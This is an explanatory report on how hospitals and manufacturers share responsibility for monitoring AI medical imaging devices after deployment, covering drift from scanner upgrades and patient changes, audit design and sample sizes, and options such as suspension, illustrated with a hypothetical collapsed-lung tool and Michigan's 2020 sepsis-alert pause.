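# Dividing responsibility for AI medical devices between hospitals and manufacturers after deployment

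## What is an AI medical device, and why can its performance change after a hospital starts using it?

An AI medical device is software that uses a trained model and that regulators treat as a medical device because its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or a similar medical use. A trained model learns its task from examples, such as thousands of X-rays labelled by doctors, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Typical devices mark suspicious areas on mammograms, measure lung nodules, or move a brain scan with a possible bleed to the top of a radiologist's reading list.

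The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for the device's design, authorisation and safety on the market. The deploying hospital, which EU AI law calls the deployer, uses the device on its patients. The device's intended purpose is the use, patients and equipment for which the manufacturer has specified it and had it assessed. If a tool was assessed only on adults, its performance on children is not established. Once the device is in use, the hospital sees the patients and can switch the device off, while the manufacturer holds the model and the authorisation to change it.

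The largest public record of these devices is the list kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, and none uses generative AI. The true number is probably a little higher, since the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* omits devices whose decision summaries the agency has not yet published. All but 61 of the listed devices came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold.

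Most authorised models stay fixed until the manufacturer issues a new release. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which only 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices reported an update with new data, and attributes this to the cost and slowness of re-approval. Regulators have since opened a faster route, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists future changes and test methods in advance, and the regulator approves them together with the device. Outside such a plan, the review requirement remains. In September 2026 the FDA refused the Australian company Harrison.ai a partial exemption from premarket review for radiology AI, so a clinically meaningful change cannot roll out to hospitals like a routine software update, according to *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026).

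A model that hasn't changed can perform worse over time because its results depend on the patients, the images and the staff around it. Drift is a change in patients, equipment or practice that alters the device's performance without any change to the model.

### Measuring performance: an invented example

A hypothetical hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day and uses an AI tool to flag collapsed lungs. Collapsed lungs appear in 2% of the X-rays, or two patients a day. The tool gives each image a score and flags those that score above a set threshold.

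Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the device flags. The tool's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 1.8 of the two collapsed lungs on an average day and misses one every five days. Specificity is the share of healthy patients the device leaves unflagged. The tool's specificity is 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 98 other patients, or 4.9 a day. Only 1.8 of the 6.7 daily flags, or 27%, are correct despite the high sensitivity and specificity, because healthy patients outnumber diseased ones by 49 to one.

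Now the hospital upgrades its X-ray scanner. The new images differ slightly from the old ones, and the model's sensitivity falls to 80%, but nobody tells the doctors or the manufacturer.

| Average day | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lungs | 2 | 2 |
| Correct flags | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Missed collapsed lungs | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| False flags | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| All flags | 6.7 | 6.5 |
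| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 25% |

Over a year the missed cases double, from 73 to 146. The number of flags, which is what the staff see, hardly moves.

Overall accuracy would not reveal the fall either. The tool classifies 94.9% of X-rays correctly before the upgrade and 94.7% after it, and a tool that never flagged an X-ray would score 98%. High accuracy can also hide low sensitivity in real devices. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, a test on chest X-rays in primary care, reports an accuracy of 95% but a sensitivity of only 48%.

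Calculating any of these figures requires a reference standard, the best available answer for each patient, to check the tool against. In its guide for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome but accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as a substitute. For a collapsed lung, the reference standard will usually have to be the radiologist's report, even though radiologists also miss some cases.

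### What changes, and who knows first

**The patients can change.** The NHS guide *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* (2023) gives two examples. A local population can grow older than the one in the training data, and a tool that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms can fail when a new variant causes different symptoms. A disease can also become less common without itself changing. If the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung dropped from 2% to 1% at the invented hospital, sensitivity and specificity could stay the same, but only about 15% of flags would be right.

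In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting it affect the women's care. They had set its threshold for recalling women for further tests using data from 2016. In 2023 the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked suspicious images above normal ones as well as before, so the team changed only the threshold, which lowered its recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. Patients, machines and clinical practice could all have changed in those seven years, and the study did not separate their effects.

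The first review came quickly, after about two weeks. Google's researchers and NHS staff worked on one team, so the people who saw the recall rate could also get the threshold reset. In ordinary use, the hospital would see the new patients first, and the manufacturer would learn about them only if someone sent it data.

An AI tool's performance can change when the scanner or its software changes. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI tool's recall rate, to nearly half of all studies. Staff caught the problem because the increase was so large, and a new threshold for the upgraded software brought the rate back to normal.

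A drop in performance is more worrying when it is hard to notice. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial tool at one threshold over 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. Sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on the Philips. The tool gave Philips images much lower scores, so it flagged only 5% of them, compared with 23.5% of the Siemens images. A busy department may see fewer flags as good news. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine raised its sensitivity to 77.1% but produced more false flags, and the team concluded that the AI may need to be withdrawn from some machines altogether. The Philips figures rest on only 35 cancers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The training data are a plausible cause, since an executive at the tool's maker said the images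 came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

Blum and colleagues compared different scanners and did not follow one hospital through a change, but a hospital that replaced a Siemens scanner with a Philips would face the same difference immediately. Its imaging department would know the date of the change, but the AI manufacturer may never learn of it, since the scanner usually comes from a different company.

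**A new release of the device.** The manufacturer knows about this change first because it wrote the release. In another case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital updated a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans and soon noticed odd results. Staff compared scans that both versions had analysed. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The audit did not establish that the new version was worse. A hospital that did not know the update date would have had trouble setting up the comparison.

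How well an AI tool works in practice can change when staff start to rely on it, even if the model, the images and the patients stay the same. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College, an emergency department uses an AI tool to move abnormal head scans up the reading list. A radiographer, the technician who takes the scan, sees a bleed in a child's brain but does not raise the alarm, assuming the tool will. Before the tool arrived, the radiographer would presumably have phoned someone. Only people in the department could notice this habit, and nothing would look wrong in the manufacturer's logs.

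**Use outside the intended purpose.** The tool in the same hypothetical case was not authorised for children, so it never prioritised the scan, and the report came several hours late. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned about a real tool that had missed a bleed in a child's brain, and the Royal College cites a study in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices. The hospital is the first to know that it is scanning a child, but it needs the manufacturer to tell it which patients the device was tested on. The Royal College therefore wants hospitals to get written confirmation from the manufacturer of the patients and uses that the device covers.

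So in four of these five situations the hospital is the first able to know, but it does not hold the model in any of them.

### How much testing comes before use

Even thorough tests before sale do not remove the need for later checks. One reason, according to the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), is that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

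The other reason is that few of these devices have been tested in registered clinical trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), a review in *PLOS Digital Health*, searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 5, 2025. It found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357. Twelve had led to a peer-reviewed publication, and three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. In radiology, 3 of 1,059 devices had a registered trial. Most of the 34 trials assessed diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure of benefit, and companies sponsored 32.

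These counts are probably somewhat low. The reviewers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and automated searches for device names, so they could have missed a trial that a university ran under another name. They also point out that missing publications do not prove poor oversight, because the FDA receives reports that the public does not see. But only an enormous undercount would change the conclusion, which an earlier survey also supports. Of the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, six were supported by a randomised trial, and only 31 had any demographic description of the patients in the tests.

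For most devices, then, a hospital cannot look up how well they perform on patients like its own, and its checks after deployment may be the first to measure this.

### Two kinds of checking

Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's legal duty to collect and act on experience with its device across all sites. In post-deployment monitoring, the hospital checks how the device works in its own setting. The Royal College compares the hospital's part to the MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for British cars, and divides it into people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool handles every relevant image promptly) and product (whether it finds what it should). A manufacturer with the right data can study the product from a distance, but it can see little of how staff use the tool.

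A hospital's own monitoring and a manufacturer's post-market surveillance are easy to confuse, even for specialists. The Royal College's guidance includes a protocol for hospitals to check a collapsed-lung tool against their own radiology reports, and calls it a post-market surveillance audit. The NHS guide tells hospitals that the developer is legally responsible for keeping a device safe and that hospitals have a responsibility to help. It also tells them to monitor the tool continuously for drift, which a clinical safety standard called DCB0160 makes a legal requirement in England and Wales. Some of the records may be held by a third company, which supplies the platform on which the hospital runs its AI tools. González and colleagues complained that, before 2024, US and EU rules did not specify when an update was due or who should notice that a model had become unreliable.

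At the hypothetical hospital, the imaging department knows the date of the scanner upgrade and has the radiologists' reports. The manufacturer can find out whether scores also dropped at other hospitals with the same scanner. But with only one extra missed case every five days, the hospital will take a long time to detect a problem from its own figures.

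## What can a hospital find out on its own?

One extra missed collapsed lung every five days gives the hypothetical hospital little evidence, but it can start investigating without the manufacturer because it already has the X-rays, the radiologists' reports and a record of what the tool flagged. How quickly it learns from them depends on what it counts.

The most practical guide comes from the Royal College of Radiologists, which in March 2026 told NHS departments to list their AI devices, decide what to monitor, collect the data and act on problems. It said one named person should be responsible for this work and report regularly to the clinical director.

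### An inventory with dates

Since October 2024, radiation rules in Britain have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps staff interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. Each entry gives the software company, the product name, the current version, the year the product was first installed and the year the current version went into use. The Royal College suggests listing AI devices for other kinds of imaging too.

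The year alone is not precise enough for spotting drift, and the inventory leaves out the scanners. A more useful log would record the date of every change to the AI tool, the scanners, the image-processing software and the way staff take the images. At the invented hospital, an auditor could then compare X-rays from before and after the scanner upgrade.

Software can keep part of this log. PACS-AI, an open platform that hospitals run themselves, records the model version, input, output, time and clinician's response for every case, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026).

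### Daily counts

The simplest check is to count how many X-rays the department took, how many the tool processed and how many it flagged. The first two numbers should match, but sometimes they don't. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging tools that together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly email lists how often each tool ran, and for two of them the count dropped to zero, though neither model was at fault. A scan series had a new name, so the routing software no longer recognised the images meant for a tool that maps nerve fibres. A change in the computer architecture had cut off the images for a tool that outlines the prostate before radiotherapy. Mayo built these tools itself, so it has access that a customer lacks, but this check needs only the hospital's own routing records.

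Not everyone records how many scans an AI tool fails to process. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, studied a commercial tool for detecting brain bleeds on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals and had no figure for these failures. Hospitals also need to check when results arrive. According to DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, the consultant Sergey Morozov told the European Congress of Radiology in 2026 that results sometimes arrive after the radiologist has finished the report.

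A hospital can catch gross failures early by counting a tool's flags. The hypothetical tool flags six or seven X-rays on an ordinary day. By chance alone, it would have a day with no flags about once in three years, and a day with 20 even more rarely. So a single day's count would be enough to detect a tool that had stopped working, or a jump like the tripled recall rate at the mammography site.

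Counting the tool's daily flags would not reveal the scanner problem, which lowers them only from 6.7 to 6.5 a day. Even if the tool stopped finding collapsed lungs altogether, it would still raise 4.9 false flags a day, and staff would need to count for about 11 days to be reasonably sure that anything had changed.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried a more refined count at two NHS trusts. They ran stored chest X-rays through two commercial tools and kept a control chart for each finding. Each chart keeps a running total of the evidence that the flag rate has moved away from the rate expected for the patients' age and sex, and signals drift when the total crosses a set threshold.

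At one trust, 898 X-rays went through the monitoring platform. Most charts showed no drift, but one tool's charts signalled drift on three findings and the other tool's on one. The team did not check the tools' answers against the correct ones, and it ran many charts without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the four signals may be due to chance. Several team members also work for the company that makes the platform.

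The charts could fail to show that the tool was missing a rare condition, because the team set them to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a flag. At the invented hospital, halved odds would mean about 3.5 flags a day, and the tool would produce more than that even if it missed every collapsed lung.

### Disagreement between the tool and the clinician

A hospital can count how often its clinicians overrule the tool. In a hypothetical example from the Royal College, the disagreement rate for collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The department could then review the affected cases and watch all collapsed-lung results more closely until it understood the cause. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, points out that researchers have not settled which measures should trigger action.

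A single disagreement rate can also hide dangerous errors. Before the scanner upgrade, the invented tool disagrees with the radiologists on 5.1 X-rays a day, made up of 4.9 false flags and 0.2 missed collapsed lungs. After the upgrade, the misses double to 0.4 a day, but the total rises only to 5.3. The department can see the doubling if it counts misses separately.

In practice, hospitals mostly monitor AI tools manually. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that the most common method was comparing the tool's results with the radiology reports afterwards. Some departments ask staff to note the tool's errors as they work, but this adds to the workload and many do it inconsistently. In *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Siontis, Ren and colleagues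 (2026) argue that clinicians notice subtle failures that automated checks miss. This is plausible, but their commentary contains no data.

### Auditing against a reference standard

An audit gives a firmer answer by comparing the tool's output with the reference standard over a defined period. The Royal College uses pneumothorax (collapsed lung) as its worked example.

The audit starts in shadow mode, in which the tool analyses the X-rays but clinicians cannot see the results. Staff then repeat it once the tool is live. In the simple version, they pull every X-ray that the tool flagged, review the image and the report, and calculate the share of flags that were correct. They also check whether the emergency doctors had already noticed the collapsed lung. At the hypothetical hospital, this means reviewing about seven X-rays a day. This version cannot measure sensitivity because it leaves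 out the cases the tool missed.

For the fuller version, staff use a text search to find reports that mention a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), skipping phrases such as "no pneumothorax". They match these reports to the tool's output, and ideally an expert radiologist rereads every X-ray on which the two disagree. Staff can then calculate sensitivity, because the reports supply the number of collapsed lungs. If the tool and the report both miss a collapsed lung, nobody rereads the X-ray, and the case is wrongly counted as a true negative.

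The shadow phase also shows what the tool could add. Staff count the collapsed lungs that the tool flagged but the original report missed, then divide by all confirmed cases to get the enhanced detection rate. If the tool found four such cases among 80 collapsed lungs, the rate would be 5%.

### How many cases an audit needs

The Royal College leaves the size and frequency of audits to each department, so the invented hospital has to work them out. Suppose the hospital measured the tool's sensitivity at 90% in its shadow phase and now wants to find out whether it has fallen to 80%.

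The hospital first chooses how often it will accept being wrong. With a one-sided 5% test, a healthy tool sets off a false alarm in 5% of audits. With 80% power, the audit catches a real fall to 80% four times out of five. The number of collapsed lungs it needs is:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Among 69 collapsed lungs, the healthy tool would miss about seven and the degraded one about 14. Since 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the hospital needs about 3,450 X-rays to find 69, which takes 35 days at 100 a day. It also needs to know whether each of those X-rays actually shows a collapsed lung.

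*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparison of current performance with a fixed minimum "specification threshold testing". A hospital that skipped the shadow phase would also have to estimate the old sensitivity. It would then need about 157 collapsed lungs from before the upgrade and 157 from after, or 79 days of X-rays for each period.

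The table applies the same error rates to the other counts and assumes that the hospital knows the old value of each.

| What the hospital counts | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade | Time to detect the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All flags per day | 6.7 | 6.5 | 2.6 years |
| All disagreements with the report per day | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.1 years |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 25% | 1 year |
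| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 35 days |

Sensitivity is the most laborious of these to measure and by far the quickest to show this fault.

A hospital that ran the 5% test every 35 days on a tool that was working properly would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so an alarm is a reason to reread cases, not proof of a fault. The hospital also has to keep its data long enough to analyze it. In the FAMOS study, the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and Luis and colleagues lost the second trust's flag-rate and image-quality data because they extracted it too late.

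A hospital can test a new release of the AI tool much faster. If its system can resubmit old images, staff can run archived images of 69 collapsed lungs through the new version and have the answer in a day. This doesn't work for a scanner upgrade, because the archived images were taken before the upgrade.

The report on a collapsed lung usually arrives within days, but for other conditions the true answer can take months. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of deployed clinical AI, therefore favours using signals that can be measured without the true answer as the warning, and patient outcomes as the confirmation.

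### Why pooled data can miss a local fault

Suppose 50 hospitals like the invented one use the same tool and pool their results, which cover 100 collapsed lungs a day. If a fault in the model cut sensitivity to 80% everywhere, the hospitals could detect it within a day from the pooled data, while each hospital alone would take five weeks.

A fault at only one of the 50 hospitals lowers the pooled sensitivity from 90% to 89.8%. To detect a change that small, the group would need about 140,000 cases of collapsed lung, or nearly four years of data. The manufacturer could instead analyze each hospital separately, but it would have the same two cases a day from the affected hospital and would still need that hospital's reports. It probably wouldn't know about the scanner upgrade either. So only the affected hospital is likely to notice the fault.

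### Breakdowns by scanner and patient group

The same dilution happens inside a hospital. If the invented hospital had two equally busy scanners and upgraded one, its overall sensitivity would fall only to 85%. An audit of all X-rays would take about 126 days to detect the drop, compared with 69 days for an audit of the upgraded scanner alone. But each additional group audited separately adds another chance of a false alarm, so it makes sense to start with the groups affected by changes in the change log.

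This method takes too long for small groups of patients. If one X-ray in 20 were of a child, and children had collapsed lungs as often as adults, the hospital would wait almost two years for 69 cases in children. Early figures from small groups can look alarming but be unreliable. At the same congress, Sarah Katharina Herber of the University Medical Center Mainz presented a test of three lung-nodule tools on 152 patients with confirmed nodules. The tools missed 70% to 100% of cases in some subgroups, but the subgroups were small, DI Europe reported.

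For such groups, counting the patients whose scans go through the tool is more useful. In the hypothetical case of the child with a brain bleed, the department had put adults' and children's scans on one reporting list, and staff did not know the tool's limits. A breakdown by age would have shown on the first day that a tool not authorised for children was sorting their scans. Once it understood this, the department kept the tool for adults and moved every child's head scan to the top of the list. Mayo runs a similar check on equipment, with an alert whenever images arrive from a scanner model new to the system.

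Language models can produce more detailed breakdowns from the text of reports. *Real World Performance Evaluation* (Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) used a year of reports on 52,719 head CTs. Three trainee doctors labelled 500 scans by hand, recording the type, location, age and size of any bleed. The team then used 400 reports to write instructions for GPT-4o and 100 to test the model.

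### When the clinician has seen the tool's answer

The 35-day figure assumes the hospital knows the correct reading of every X-ray, but usually it has only the radiologist's report. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI tools read 3,902 head scans, of which 176 had a confirmed bleed. The tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, eight of which the second radiologist had also missed. An audit that treated the first radiologist's reports as correct would have counted those 24 flags as false positives.

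If the radiologist's misses are unrelated to the tool's, they have little effect on the sensitivity figure, because those cases are left out of the calculation. But if the radiologist has seen the tool's output, that output becomes part of the reference standard used to test it, a problem statisticians call incorporation bias. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge this in their study, in which the radiologists had the tool's results while they dictated.

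Suppose that radiologists at the hypothetical hospital confirm every correct flag but find only half of the collapsed lungs that the tool misses. After the upgrade, the tool flags 80 out of every 100 collapsed lungs. The radiologists' reports include those 80 and 10 of the 20 it missed, so the measured sensitivity is 80 out of 90, or 89%. The hospital would compare this with the 90% from the shadow phase and conclude that the tool's performance had not changed.

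The Royal College suggests that staff who only want to detect a change over time need not establish the truth of every case, provided they use the same method throughout. This is sensible, but the method stays the same only if the radiologists rely on the tool to the same degree. Luis and colleagues have some evidence that reliance can grow. They asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the tools' findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the tools did not rise at one trust, but their statistical model implies a rise from about 70% to about 83% at the other.

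That could be automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without enough checking, or the readers may have learned when to trust the tool. The study could not distinguish between these explanations. No single reader's results crossed the control limits. The readers at the second trust were trainees who fitted the sessions around their clinical work.

A hospital can get around the bias by having radiologists read some X-rays without seeing the tool's output. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that a tool has called normal. This would also catch cases that the tool and the first reader both missed. But this is slow: after the upgrade, about one in 234 of the invented hospital's unflagged X-rays contains a collapsed lung, so a radiologist who reread 20 a day would find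 one about every 12 days.

Tools that predict illness are also hard to evaluate because if a tool warns of an infection and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* explains that the more such a tool helps, the worse it appears. Hiding the output for randomly chosen patients would give data unaffected by the warnings, but those patients might lose a real benefit. Tools that detect an existing condition, such as a collapsed lung, avoid this problem because the condition is already visible when the tool flags it, so treatment does not erase the evidence.

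### Software that reads the reports

Reading thousands of reports by hand is impractical, so several teams have tried using language models instead. Flanders and colleagues used nine models to classify each report by whether the patient had a brain bleed. Two radiologists then checked 1,726 reports, mostly ones where the models and the commercial tool disagreed, and judged 236 of them (14%) too vague or incomplete to tell. On the rest, the strongest open model detected 85% of the bleeds and correctly classified 72% of the reports without one. One common mistake was counting scalp swelling as a bleed inside the skull.

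These cases were chosen to be hard. Flanders and colleagues also describe a larger American study in which a language model missed one bleed among 200 reports, but those were randomly chosen from cases the commercial tool had flagged. They recommend using a vote among several models rather than a single model because the vote agreed better with the commercial tool. This is weak support, since agreement with the tool being tested does not show that the labels are right.

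When a disease is rare, small labelling errors can make an accurate diagnostic tool look much worse than it is. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi et al., 2025) simulated 10,000 cases, 10% of them with the disease. The simulated language model labelled every diseased patient correctly but wrongly labelled 10% of the healthy patients as diseased. Judged against those labels, a perfect diagnostic tool appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%, because nearly half of the patients labelled as diseased were healthy.

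Collapsed lungs are rarer still, at 2% of X-rays. If software misread 1% of the invented hospital's healthy reports as positive, the tool's measured sensitivity would be 62% when the true figure was 90%. A person could correct this by checking every report the software marked as positive, about three a day.

### A second model as a check

A different approach doesn't use reports. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to find brain bleeds and compared the models' answers with those of an FDA-cleared commercial tool on 2,919 head CTs. A radiologist could have more confidence in the tool's answer when more of the five models agreed with it.

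The commercial tool was wrong on 592 scans. In 454 of these, at least one of the five models disagreed with it. In the other 138, all five agreed with the wrong answer, mostly because the bleed was extremely subtle or something else on the scan closely resembled one. So the check gave no warning for 23% of the errors, and the models' agreement might have made a doctor trust those answers more.

The check is also weakest on missed cases, where the invented hospital needs it. When 5% of scans had a bleed, it helped with scans that the commercial tool had flagged. For scans the tool had marked clear, extra review improved accuracy by only 0.41%, while 1.4% of scans would have gone to review although the tool's answer was right. Collapsed lungs are less common than bleeds were in those scans.

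Disagreement between models could still help a hospital decide which cases to have an expert read. The commercial tool was wrong on 35% of the scans where the models were split, but on 9% of those where all five agreed with it. Dolin and colleagues recommend this selection method, called active labelling, to save expert time. They also describe tests that compare images from before and after a given date and don't require the correct answers. Such a test can show that the X-rays have changed, but not that the tool has got worse. They argue for these methods but do not try them in a hospital.

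A hospital would also have to build the second model. Fang's team used 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition, and gains levelled off after about 10,000. Few hospitals could do this for every tool they buy. There is also little evidence on how well any of these methods work in live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found only a small number of strong studies of live monitoring, with radiology and high-income countries over-represented.

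### What the hospital usually cannot see

Many tools give the hospital only a flag, not the score behind it, which makes monitoring much harder. The FDA-cleared tool in Fang and colleagues' study gave a yes-or-no answer and marked the suspicious slices. The Swiss mammography tool gave images from Philips machines much lower scores, and a hospital with access to the scores could have seen the shift across all its images without waiting for cancers to be diagnosed. The invented hospital would have 100 scores a day to monitor, compared with two collapsed lungs.

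The training data are usually hidden as well, so the hospital cannot check whether the manufacturer used images from the hospital's make of scanner. This also makes a second model less useful as a check, because models that share training data may well share mistakes. Fang and colleagues could not find out whether the commercial tool was trained on the same public scans as their own models.

A hospital that finds a fall in sensitivity needs other hospitals' results to tell whether the fault lies in its own department or in the product. The Royal College runs a voluntary registry where British departments can find others with the same tool and ask about their results, but it held no performance data when Chow and colleagues wrote in 2025. The American College of Radiology has launched a registry, Assess-AI, that is meant to collect such data across the United States.

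Finally, the manufacturer may change the software without telling the users. A hospital can detect some of these changes by running the same set of old X-rays through the tool every month. If the tool flags different images than it did last month, the software or its settings have changed. If it flags the same images, the software may still have changed in a way that affects only images unlike those in the set.

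## What can a hospital stop or change on its own?

A hospital that suspects a fault can act before anyone has proved it. The hospital controls which images reach the tool, who sees the results and what staff do with them. It usually cannot alter the model, so its own measures can limit the harm from a fault but cannot fix it.

### From a warning to withdrawal

The mildest step is to warn the people who use the tool. At the hypothetical hospital, where the scanner upgrade cut sensitivity from 90% to 80%, staff could be told that an X-ray without a flag is now twice as likely to show a collapsed lung. The hospital needs an up-to-date list of users and preferably a notice on the screen where results appear, because an email may not reach a temporary doctor on a night shift. The tool still misses 0.4 cases a day after the warning, and the hospital is relying on users to remember it.

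Retraining staff helps when the problem is how they use the tool. The radiographer who expected the software to raise the alarm about a child's brain bleed needed to change that habit, and a better model would not have changed it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) advises hospitals to teach staff how not to use a model as well as how to use it. In one of its examples, radiologists who relied too much on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms became less likely to detect disease. Training takes staff time, and the hospital has to repeat it when new people join.

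A hospital can also require a second reading of the X-rays the tool did not flag. At the invented hospital that is about 94 X-rays a day, or three hours' work at two minutes each, to find 0.4 collapsed lungs. If the hospital has other scanners, it can save time by limiting the rule to the upgraded one. The reading list has to be able to send chosen images to a second reader, and someone has to check that the second readings work. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, an American nonprofit that studies the safety of medical devices, made this last point in November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He was sceptical of nominal human review. A hospital can require a clinician to look at an X-ray, but a brief glance does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors.

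A hospital can go further and exclude a scanner or a patient group. Image files normally record the scanner model and the patient's age, so routing software can keep the tool from receiving any images from one machine or any images of children. If the hospital had two equally busy scanners and excluded one after upgrading it, it would lose early warning on 0.8 true cases a day from that scanner and keep it on the 0.9 a day that the tool still finds on the other. The main danger is that staff who see no flag may assume the tool has checked the image, so each excluded X-ray needs a visible label.

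Some manufacturers let hospitals change certain settings, most importantly the threshold. To change it, a hospital needs administrator access, instructions that list the setting as adjustable, and an audit at the new value. Lowering the threshold finds more cases, but it also produces more false flags and may not restore all the lost sensitivity, as with the Philips machine in the Swiss mammography study.

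A hospital can delay an update when the software runs on its own servers. A cloud tool may change for every customer at once, so the hospital would need the manufacturer's agreement to stay on the old version. The NHS guide makes hospitals responsible for assessing the effect of a developer's changes, which is a good reason to hold a release until staff have tested it on archived images. During the delay, the old version keeps its known faults, and the manufacturer eventually stops supporting it. Hospitals should normally install a release that fixes a safety problem quickly.

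Suspension means the hospital stops using the tool, for some or all patients, until it is judged safe again. The hospital can stop sending images to the tool, or keep sending them and hide the results. Hiding the results is usually better where the software allows it, because the tool returns to shadow mode and the radiologists' reports again provide an unbiased check on it. The hospital needs another way to do the tool's work and, ideally, a contract that does not penalise it for stopping. It must also tell the manufacturer, partly because the cause of the problem is still unknown and other hospitals are still using the same product.

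Ending use also means removing the tool from every protocol, keeping the old logs and finding a replacement. Neither suspending the tool nor ending its use helps patients whose condition it has already missed. If the invented hospital took 35 days to notice the fall in sensitivity, the tool would have missed about 14 collapsed lungs in that time. The hospital would have to reread some 3,300 unflagged X-rays to find any that the radiologists also missed.

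### Michigan's sepsis alert, April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital suspended its use of the Epic Sepsis Model early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The model, made by the patient-records company Epic Systems, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scored each patient from 0 to 100, and the hospital had set it to alert staff at a score of 6. Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that other hospitals used 5 or 6, so the vendor had let hospitals choose this setting.

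Three to four weeks after the first Covid-19 admission, nurses complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital's clinical AI committee paused them. In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues attribute the problem to a change in the patients. Before the pandemic, a fever often pointed to a bacterial infection that could lead to sepsis, but now many feverish patients had a virus. Karandeep Singh, who chairs the committee, co-wrote the letter.

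The alert became more burdensome in Michigan and elsewhere. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before the first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. The number of hospital patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

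It is much less clear whether the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct. Singh also co-wrote this study, so the two accounts are not independent, and another co-author of the letter worked for Bayesian Health, which sells a competing sepsis tool. Michigan did not need to know whether the model was less accurate before acting, because even accurate alerts are little use if nurses cannot respond to them, and the hospital's response to an alert assumed bacterial sepsis. Neither publication reports what happened to patients once the alerts stopped, so the case shows that a hospital can switch a tool off quickly, but not that patients were safer as a result.

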